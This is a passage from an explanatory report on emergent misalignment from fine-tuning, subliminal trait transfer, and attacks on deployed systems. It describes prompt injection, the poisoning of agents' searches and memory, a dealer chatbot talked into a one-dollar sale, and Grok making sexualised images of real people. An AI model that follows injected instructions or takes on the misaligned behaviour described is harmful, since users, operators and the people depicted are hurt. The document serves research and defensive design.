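One explanation is that pretraining has already given the model a harmful persona, a character learned from human writing, and that fine-tuning strengthens it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that the effect also occurs outside code by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, but the matching correct answers did not.

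They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many features, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning and steered the model with each in turn. Ten strongly affected misalignment, most of all one they call the toxic persona. Steering the original GPT-4o toward this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed them. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment. A reward is a single score and carries far less information than an example text, so the model probably drew on something it had already learned.

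Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice led to misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields. Steering with a single feature made one aligned model give misaligned answers 62% of the time. Features chosen at random almost never had this effect. How much fine-tuning had strengthened a feature did not predict how well it worked for steering, which suggests that strengthened personas are not the full explanation. Weakened features seem to matter as well. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reactivating some features that fine-tuning had weakened made misaligned models aligned again.

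Harmful content alone does not explain the effect either. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and many of the documents they found were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers based on the same content did, so either the question-and-answer form or the machine-written phrasing must contribute. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* criticises this line of research for relying on "subjectively defined manipulations" of a model's internals, and Vetter and colleagues did choose which features to test partly by hand.

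Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that a general solution is easier to learn than a narrow one. A dataset of bad financial advice has no examples on other subjects, so a model that gives harmful answers about everything can fit it as well as one that gives them only about money. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), they argue that the general solution is more stable and reaches a lower loss. This is compatible with the persona explanation, since a harmful character the model has already learned could make the general solution easy to reach.

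If a narrow solution exists but is harder to find, training the model differently might reach it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for one by varying how the learning rate changed over time while they trained a model on risky financial advice. They searched for pairs of runs in which one run had both lower training loss and better alignment than the other. With 24 test questions, the largest such advantage in alignment was about 16 points out of 100, but with 320 questions it was only about 2. In general, misalignment rose as training loss fell. They found no good narrow solution, but they tested only one model and one dataset, and all the runs may have reached similar solutions.

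Another result from the same researchers fits neither explanation well. They fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. Popular chemistry answers do not imply an intent to harm, so some of the change may be a loss of earlier safety training.

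In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) propose another cause, a conflict between what the model learns to say and what it still represents as true. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extremely wrong one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. In mathematics, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. The fine-tuned models gave wrong answers when they wrote their own, but still assigned more probability to the true answers in multiple-choice tests.

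The researchers also taught the model 12 false facts about recent events, one at a time. Misalignment was greater when a probe showed that the model still represented the true version more strongly (correlation 0.96). They then produced the false examples in two ways. For one version, they told the model writing the examples to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. For the other, they gave it a description of a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. They removed both prompts from the training data. The version written from the description caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

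These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found slightly more misalignment after subtle errors than after obvious ones. Part of the difference may come from scoring, because the obviously wrong data in Wang's study made models more likely to give absurd answers, which the group classed as incoherent and resampled. The two groups also used different models and different kinds of errors.

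### The kind of harm varies with the data

A single misalignment rate can hide most of what has changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training data. If $r$ is how often a model shows a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ how often it does so afterwards, the shift is

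$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.5, because 60% is halfway from the starting rate of 20% to 100%.

Models trained on insecure code and models trained on one set of wrong mathematics both scored zero on average on the eight questions from the insecure-code study. Yet the insecure code had shifted discrimination by 0.18, and the mathematics had shifted deception by 0.31. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same score on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour. The score tracked the overall amount of change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but it was a weak indicator of deception.

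The same datasets also affected models very differently. The average shift was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B and almost zero for Qwen3.8-27B, and model size did not explain the differences. Ministral-3-14B also lost some general ability. The study used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Those weights may have had less influence in Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual architecture, so its result does not guarantee that other training methods would be safe. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once. They also point out that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different data and models, so nobody can yet say which one fits best.

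### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these experiments, an expert could find something wrong with most of the examples. But in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the data seems unrelated to the trait it transmits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the process. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for instance through a system prompt telling it to love cats. The teacher then answers unrelated questions, and a student model trains on those answers. When asked about animals, the student often shares the teacher's preference. In the main experiment by Cloud and colleagues, the trait was a love of owls, and the student trained only on number sequences, filtered to remove any reference to the trait. Models can also pick up harmful traits this way. Hughes, in *The best solution is to murder him in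 his sleep*, describes models acquiring violent tendencies from data that never mentioned violence.

A simplified calculation shows how this is possible when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose a small change $d$ in those weights gave the teacher its trait. Let the matrix $J$ describe how small changes in the weights affect the outputs on the training prompts, so that the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $Jd$. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, its first step is $\eta J^{\top}Jd$. The overlap of that step with the teacher's change is

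$$d \cdot (\eta J^{\top}Jd) = \eta\,\lVert Jd \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and it moves towards that change whenever the change affects the outputs, even if the prompts are only requests for numbers. If the student had started from different weights, the difference in outputs would not be $Jd$ and the argument would fail.

This calculation does not cover a teacher given only a system prompt, because a prompt does not change the weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They averaged a model's activations with and without the prompt and took the difference as a steering vector. Number sequences from a model steered with this vector instead of prompted also passed on the trait. When they removed the vector from a prompted teacher, the trait barely transferred.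 Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer, and steering with their vectors did not work either. Different models represent a concept in different directions, which would explain why a student built on a different model from the teacher usually learns little.

Other researchers have traced the signal in the data to a small set of divergence tokens, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). These are the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Masking them during training removes most of the transfer.

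A shared starting model makes transfer much stronger but is not necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is required, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weak transfer without it. They taught small models animal preferences through number sequences and compared each student with control students whose teacher had no such preference. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name the animal, and the median increase in probability in those cases.

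| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Using a teacher from another model family is therefore a useful precaution for number data, but it does not always work. Transfer between different models can also occur when the questions cover a broad range of subjects. Another common method trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not only on finished text. With this method, Tang and colleagues found that transfer was not consistently stronger when the teacher and student were the same model. Much of the transfer came from the probabilities of animal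 names, which never appeared in the text.

Subliminal learning suggests another interpretation of the false-fact experiment by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues. The model wrote its own training examples, and for one version it had instructions to state a falsehood without admitting it. Even with the instructions removed, the examples may have passed on some of that concealment along with the false fact, though the researchers did not test for this.

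### What inspection misses

Reading the data is still worthwhile because it finds openly bad material. Two automatic screens used by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues flagged 76% to 99% of the examples in sets of harmful medical and financial advice, but at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset. Measuring how strongly the data activated personas such as dishonesty detected the falsehoods, but could not show which version of a dataset caused more misalignment.

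Subliminal learning may leave nothing in the data that a reader could notice. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that generated the numbers could not identify those linked to a trait better than chance. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters had left in some related references, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. Statistics may reveal more than reading does. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, artificial sequences that copied only how often the teacher used each number preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. To check for unusual number frequencies, an inspector would need comparable data from a teacher without the trait.

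A developer should therefore record which model wrote any machine-written examples, what system prompt it had, and whether anyone had fine-tuned it. These records can reveal risks that are not visible in the text, so a dataset from an unknown model is harder to trust even if it looks clean.

### A procedure for checking a dataset

The experiments support a test of the trained model as well as the data:

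1. Build a matched control. Keep the prompts, number of examples and training settings the same, but replace the doubtful answers with good ones. Test the original model too, since the upvoted chemistry answers caused some misalignment and a control can have the same problem.
2. Ask both fine-tuned models questions unrelated to the training subject. Score several kinds of harm separately, and check general ability and coherence so that confusion does not pass for malice.
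3. Ask the same questions again in the format of the training data. For a programming dataset, request answers as code; for a customer-service dataset, use its system prompt and typical subjects. Include any phrase that appears in many of the examples.
4. Save and test several checkpoints, and repeat the training with another random seed if the budget allows.

The number of answers matters because a dangerous behaviour can be rare. If 0.41% of answers are misaligned, a test with 240 answers has a 37% chance of finding none, but with 800 answers the chance is under 4%. Even if none of the 800 answers are misaligned, they are weak evidence of how the model would answer questions outside the test.

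Testing checkpoints during fine-tuning shows whether misalignment is still rising. When Betley and colleagues tested a Qwen model every ten steps, models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in their answers to the unrelated questions after about 40 steps. They had already begun to differ in how often they wrote insecure code, and the ability to write it kept improving after that point. Stopping early would not give a model that had fully learned the task and avoided the misalignment. A developer also has to test with the settings that will produce the released model, because a lower learning rate or shorter run may make a bad dataset look harmless.

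If the fine-tuned model is clearly worse than its control on unrelated questions, the answers are the likely cause. If it is worse only when prompts use the training format, the developer should still treat that as a failure, because users of a specialised model will often write in that format. Finding the individual examples responsible also requires data attribution.

### Remedies and what they leave behind

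Early results suggested that good data could easily prevent or reverse the misalignment. Betley and colleagues report that, in the OpenAI experiments, at least 75% of a mixed dataset had to be insecure code before misalignment appeared. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues repeated both remedies and added test questions formatted like the training data. They also tested inoculation prompting, which adds to each training example an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour. In one case, the instruction tells the model to answer trivia questions incorrectly. The model can then learn the behaviour as obedience to an instruction, which the developer removes after training.

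| Remedy | Model | Misaligned answers, plain questions | With cues from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Train on insecure code, then on 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| State in training that wrong trivia answers are intended; another model wrote them | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | About 22% |
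| The same, with answers the model wrote itself | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | About 12% |

For the code datasets, the cue was a system prompt asking for answers as a Python string. For the trivia datasets, it was the exact instruction used in training.

Mixing in good examples mostly hid the problem. In another test, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a set of recipes in which 20% were poisonous, and every poisonous recipe was for a fish dish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip. None of the good recipes involved fish, so nothing in them counteracted the link between fish and harmful answers. Good examples should therefore share the subject and format of the bad ones, though these experiments did not test how well that works.

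Retraining after the bad data worked much better than mixing, even though the insecure code made up a larger share of all the examples the model saw. The remaining misalignment was concentrated in two of the eight questions, where the rate was much higher than the average of 0.41%. The OpenAI experiments, in which 200 examples seemed sufficient, did not include this kind of test, so a developer should check the retrained model in the training format as well.

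In inoculation prompting, the instruction added during training can become a trigger for the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless personal facts that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. When asked its name in the training format, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. But in the nine models where the instruction had worked, including it again in the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, and some models responded the same way to "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between runs, and a different instruction left far fewer triggers. Including the model's reasoning in the training examples also reduced the side effect but did not eliminate it. Anthropic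 has used inoculation prompting to train its production models, but the side effect may be weaker there because the model learns from its own outputs and reasoning.

The safest remedy is to remove or correct the bad answers before training. If a model has already learned from them, going back to the earlier version and training it on corrected data avoids having to show that a repair worked. Where that is impossible, retraining on good examples has had the best results so far. For harmless but false answers, such as the wrong trivia answers, Dubiński and colleagues tested only inoculation prompting, so their results do not show how well mixing or retraining would work. For updates to a model's knowledge, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues recommend checking both whether the model repeats a new fact and whether it represents that fact as true. Examples that explain the fact's causes and consequences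 may help, since false facts taught that way caused less misalignment.

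## Limiting how inputs can steer a deployed system

Inputs can steer even a model trained on sound data, because the context affects the output without changing the weights. Limiting this is mostly the job of the operator, the company or person who deploys the model and decides what the system may read and do.

### Why text alone can steer a model

When a chatbot answers, the operator's software joins everything in the context into one sequence of tokens. Marker tokens show where the developer's text ends and the user's begins, and post-training teaches the model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's. Text in a fetched page should not count as an instruction unless the user wants it to. But this ranking is a learned tendency, and nothing in the program enforces it. Text from a web page and text from the system prompt both enter the same calculation of the next token.

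Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the contents of the form separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. Language models have no such separate channel. Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document wouldn't work, because users often want it to follow some of them. If a user asks an assistant to do what a colleague's email requests, the assistant should act on that email but disregard the same words in an email from a stranger. The model has to infer which instructions the user wants it to follow, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

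Input can also steer a model without containing any instruction, as in the earlier example of a page about the Great Wall. A model that ignores every instruction in a web page could still treat the page's claims as true.

### Users who talk a system out of its role

The best-known early case is from December 2023, when a car dealer in Watsonville, California, ran a chatbot based on ChatGPT on its website. A visitor, Chris Bakke, told it to agree with anything the customer said and to call every reply a legally binding offer. Bakke then offered one dollar for a Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted. Other visitors got it to write computer code. The dealer took the chatbot down and did not honour the offer.

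Current models resist this much better, at least when the developer has told them what to refuse. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured 99.99% robustness for GPT-6 Sol against direct attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. This score applies when a user's request conflicts with the developer's instructions. If the system prompt is only "help our customers", a request for computer code doesn't conflict with it, so the model has no instruction to refuse the request.

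### Whether users defeated Grok's limits

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is built into the social network X, is notorious for extremist posts. Around the start of 2026, people also used it to digitally undress real people, including children, in photographs. The fullest official account so far is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which examines whether both companies complied with Canada's privacy law for businesses.

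Since about April 2025, users had been able to ask the public @Grok account to edit images, and it posted the results in the same thread. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. Sexualised images spread within days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million of them between 29 December and 8 January, or over 11,000 an hour, including more than 23,000 images of children in total. Some news reports put the rate at about 6,000 an hour, and the commissioner took no position on the exact number.

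X and xAI blamed "adversarial users" who got around the safeguards with innocent-sounding words. This is partly right. xAI's rules banned sexualising children and showing real people in a pornographic way, and it had filters on both requests and outputs. Some of those filters looked for keywords, so users could get past them by avoiding the listed words.

The commissioner nevertheless found that the companies had launched the tool without properly assessing its risks or building robust safeguards. X's privacy assessment covered an older image model. X did not add Grok Imagine to it until March 2026, although the newer model had been in use since July 2025. xAI had no separate assessment for @Grok, even though @Grok posts its images publicly. xAI's general assessment mentioned sexual exploitation, but the main extra precaution was a limit on requests from logged-out users. In that assessment,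 xAI rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk and did not consider that large numbers of users might request them.

The repairs also suggest that stronger limits were feasible earlier. X and xAI began investigating on 28 December. xAI blocked such requests to @Grok on 8 January and to its other versions of Grok on 14 January. The commissioner concluded that the companies could have built a safer tool from the outset at comparable cost. The repairs were incomplete, though. X reported that violations had fallen by about half but did not say how many there had been, and in June the commissioner still considered the complaint unresolved. The companies declined to suspend the tool in the meantime, and Commissioner Philippe Dufresne said he could not force them to, as reported by FIPA (2026), a Canadian privacy association.

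Other regulators have yet to reach conclusions. The British regulator Ofcom still had its case open on 14 October (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not found that X broke the law. The European Commission's case was pending in early December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) points out that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

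Vergnolle argues that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The Canadian findings describe weak safeguards and poor assessment, not deliberate removal, but they support the view that missing limits mattered more than clever users. A few people will get past almost any filter, but one that fails thousands of times an hour because people use different words was never adequate for a tool that edits strangers' photographs.

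### Instructions hidden in pages and files

In prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in a web page, an email or a shared file, perhaps in text too small or faint for a person to notice. When a user, who has usually done nothing wrong, asks the assistant to summarise the material, the assistant may carry out the hidden instruction as well. If the assistant can only write a summary, the summary will be wrong, but if it can also read the user's mailbox and send messages, it may pass private data to the attacker. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data this way without the user clicking anything.

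Developers now publish success rates for attacks that place instructions in outside material. OpenAI reported a score of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol, meaning about 2.9% of the attacks worked. Digital Applied (2026) cites results from an Anthropic system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. In programming tasks, attacks that adapt to the model's responses succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, released in June, and 2.09% of the time against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

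These rates sound low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

At a success rate of 1%, an attacker can expect 10 successes in 1,000 attempts, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 23,000. The attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts. The table applies the formula to the published figures, treating each as the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

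| Model and type of attack | Success rate | Expected successes in 1,000 attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, user overrides instructions | 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5, injection while programming | 0.41% | 4 | 98% |
| Any model with a 1% rate | 1% | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, injection while programming | 2.09% | 21 | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol, injection from outside material | 2.87% | 29 | Over 99.9% |

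The companies used different attacks and tasks, so the table can't show whose model is safer. Even for a single model, the attack success rate varies greatly with the task. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February system card, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

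These results also show that attempts are not independent. If they were, a rate of 17.8% would give at least one success in 98% of cases after 20 attempts. Instead, about a fifth of cases withstood all 200, so some must be much harder to attack than others. An average of 1% could likewise mean that one attack text in a hundred works every time and the others never do. Suppose an attacker picks one of these texts at random and puts it on a page that 1,000 assistants read. The expected number of successes is still 10, but there is a 99% chance that none of the assistants obey and a 1% chance that all of them do. This second pattern is worse for the operator of many copies of the same assistant, because a long period without a successful attack is little evidence that the next one will fail.

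Outside tests suggest that models are improving but remain vulnerable. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor says that no other known benchmark has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in such results, but a successful attack is still evidence that a model is vulnerable.

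### False pages found by search

An attacker can sometimes steer an agent just by leaving a comment on a web page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with sources. An attacker can't predict the searches, but the researchers found that the same pages kept turning up. They asked 176 questions in 11 groups, on subjects such as cancelling a subscription or choosing antivirus software. Between 17% and 23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved came from sites where anyone can contribute, mostly Reddit. One YouTube video appeared in the results for all 11 questions in a group on comparing products.

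The researchers then invented products, services and restaurants and tried to get the agents to recommend them. To avoid misleading real people, they altered the search results before the agent received them, without changing anything on the web. In the main test, they added about 13 words to the short extract shown for a single page in the search results. One addition simply recommended a nonexistent Mexican restaurant near Austin, Texas, and the agent then called it "highly recommended" in its report.

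| Agent | Agent retrieved the altered page | Report named the invented entity | Report named it, counting only runs that retrieved the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The attack reached 38% to 51% of reports, the range given in the paper's abstract, when counting only runs in which the agent saw the altered text. Over all runs, the rate was 22% to 37%. The attack still worked when the agents read whole Reddit discussions. With about 130 words added at the end of three discussions, 18% to 31% of reports named the invented entity, although the addition made up at most 4% of the text the agents retrieved.

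The attack's success varied with the subject. Once an agent had retrieved the page, it named an invented roadside assistance service 45% to 100% of the time, but an invented cryptocurrency at most 30% of the time. Questions about weight-loss supplements gave attackers almost no opportunity because few pages that anyone can edit appeared repeatedly in the results. In a larger test of 460 questions about little-studied supplements, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound 10% of the time. After an early draft of the study appeared, moderators of supplement forums reported that people were already trying such attacks, and changed their rules.

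A real comment has to pass moderation and be indexed by a search engine, and the simulation makes the attack look easier by skipping both steps. But it also makes the attack harder by always placing the added text last, where an agent is most likely to cut it off. Testing the attack on commercial agents would have meant posting false text on the live web, so the researchers only measured how often those agents cite pages to which anyone can contribute. Such pages made up 12.1% of the sources cited by Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those cited by OpenAI's equivalent. Gemini may therefore be more exposed, but nobody has measured how often either agent would repeat false text posted on such pages.

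Filtering out the least predictable text failed because the planted sentences were more fluent than ordinary forum posts, so a filter would have discarded genuine comments first. The researchers also tried to detect attacks by comparing finished reports, but an attacked report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on one topic resembled each other. This comparison is weak because those clean reports answered different questions. Still, a reader probably could not spot one invented restaurant in a list of real ones without looking it up.

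Excluding eight sites with user contributions blocked the attack. The researchers say this degrades reports, but the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They caution that the score hardly reflects the kind of sources a report uses. An operator could reasonably exclude such sites for medical questions and keep them for advice on cancelling a subscription, where other customers may be the best source.

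### The Pravda dispute

Governments and their supporters can do the same on a much larger scale. Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites, republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, report that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In their audit, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. They describe the network's publishing as a deliberate strategy to influence AI models, often called LLM grooming.

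Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Misinformation Review. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and two thirds of those came from Gemini. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of them used it to support a false claim.

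The type of question explains much of the variation in the second count:

| Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five taken from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 | 9% |
| Five matching very specific Pravda stories | 160 | 20 | 12.5% |
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 | 0% |

The study would have found no Pravda citations if it had used only the debunked claims, and 12.5% if it had used only the specific stories. A search returns major news outlets' articles when they have covered a claim, but it returns Pravda pages when those are the only ones on the subject, as with a supposed laboratory in Armenia. Results varied even between questions of the same type. In *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), the appendix by Alyukov and colleagues, NewsGuard's question about whether Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth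 Social drew no Pravda citations. The choice of chatbot also matters, since Copilot gave a quarter of the answers but almost all the Pravda citations.

Neither the 33% nor the 5% figure measures how often ordinary users meet these claims, because neither group sampled the questions people actually ask. If one question in a thousand concerned an obscure Pravda story and 12.5% of the answers to those questions cited the network, users would see a citation in about one answer in 8,000. We also cannot tell how much of the gap between the two studies comes from the questions they used. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters and of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. Ridl, a site about Russian politics, notes that NewsGuard has not fully disclosed its method.

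Alyukov and colleagues conclude that gaps in reliable coverage, known as data voids, explain the citations better than grooming does. They reason that successful grooming would have produced citations across all types of question. This test is weak because anyone trying to influence chatbots would do best on subjects that nobody else covers, and success there would produce the same pattern of citations as a data void. The researchers accept that somebody may create such gaps on purpose, and Lawfare describes both accidental and deliberate cases. Both accounts can be true, since a chatbot may find a page because of a data void even if somebody wrote that page to influence chatbots.

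Neither study shows that Pravda articles changed any model's weights through poisoned training documents. Whatever the network intended, an operator whose chatbot uses search should have it say when it has found only one source or only unreliable ones, and should allow it to give no answer. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, about a third of the answers that cited Pravda without endorsing its claim presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives readers no hint that the site is known for disinformation.

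Newer campaigns use the same method. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a fake American think tank, which the Guardian reported on in August 2026. The site published more than half a million words in nine days to make chatbots argue in Israel's favour. A researcher at the Quincy Institute, an American foreign policy think tank, wrote that an advertising firm had built the site for nearly a million dollars of Israeli government money. How much it changed chatbots' answers is unknown.

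### False notes in long-term memory

Saved notes can carry an injection into later conversations. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a page about travel disruption, where hidden text names a company as the official provider for emergency bookings, and saves this as a useful fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the company. By then the page may be gone and the user has probably forgotten it, so neither the request nor the answer looks suspicious.

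An attacker can plant false records in an agent's memory without direct access to it. Academic researchers demonstrated this with MINJA, an attack presented in 2025 that uses ordinary-looking queries. They planted the records over 95% of the time and changed the agent's later behaviour over 70% of the time. Success rates against real products may be lower. A January 2026 paper on agents that handle health records noted that the tests took place under idealised conditions, and the models tested, such as GPT-4o-mini, are now old.

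Forcepoint proposes storing each note in an agent's memory with its source, the type of source and whether the user confirmed it. The software then raises a note's risk score if it is written to shape future behaviour or introduces an unfamiliar company, and gives extra weight to anything about payments or security contacts. If a new note contradicts an old one, the system prompts the user before replacing it. TechRadar objects that this only makes poisoning harder, because an agent will still rely on whatever gets through. That is true of the scores, but the source records also let the operator find and delete every note that came from a page that turns out to be hostile.

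### An order of work for operators

Developers should first define the system's intended use in writing, because every later check depends on it. The definition for a car dealer's chatbot might allow it to answer questions about stock and book test drives, but not to agree to a price. The definition should also list foreseeable misuse, which for a photo-editing tool would include harmful edits to pictures of strangers. The law firm Gowling WLG reads the Canadian findings on Grok as a sign that companies may have to plan for such misuse as well as for the intended use.

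Next, the operator should limit what the system can do. This step deserves the most effort because it works however often the model is fooled. If prices come from the dealer's database and only an employee can approve a sale, a chatbot that agrees to sell a car for a dollar is embarrassing but harmless. The most dangerous systems combine access to private data, exposure to outside text and a way to send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents an injected instruction from stealing data. For example, an assistant that reads the user's email could summarise web pages in a separate session without access to the mailbox.

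The operator should then mark outside text as untrusted. At a minimum, the software puts each fetched page between clear markers and tells the model to treat it as information, not instructions. The model may still ignore the markers, so a stricter design uses two models. One reads the untrusted page but has no tools, and it can return only a value in a fixed format, such as a date or a price. The other has the tools but never sees the page. A field that accepts only a date blocks a hidden instruction to forward emails, but it doesn't block a false date. Similarly, a field that accepts names can let through the name of an invented restaurant. For facts that matter, the system therefore needs a second source that the same person could not have written, which rules out another comment on the same forum.

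Checks on actions and outputs come next, since they deal with whatever the earlier steps let through. Ordinary program code can enforce simple rules, for instance that a refund never exceeds the original payment. Only actions that are costly or hard to undo should need a person's approval, because people who have to approve everything soon stop reading the requests. For image tools, checking the finished picture is more useful than checking the request, which users can reword at will. Suppose that 1% of injections succeed against the model and a check stops 90% of the resulting actions. In 1,000 attempts, the expected number of successes falls from 10 to 1, but there is still a 63% chance of at least one. If the check is a language model that reads the same page, the hidden text may fool both models, and that chance will be higher.

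Finally, the operator should test the whole system by attacking it before launch and after every change of model, prompt or tool. The tests should cover every route by which text gets in, including files and saved notes, and testers should adapt their attacks to what they see, as real attackers do. As with fine-tuned models, a small test in which no attack succeeds is weak evidence of safety. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the operator can be about 95% confident that the success rate of such attacks is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 failed attempts with no successes. After launch, the operator should keep counting attempted and successful attacks in real traffic. The Canadian commissioner asked X and xAI for regular monitoring and a yearly outside audit with statistics on how well the safeguards work. Those statistics should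 include the number of attempts and the number of times the safeguards failed, so that readers can see the original failure rate when a company reports that it has halved.

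## Running a social media bot that hostile users can reach

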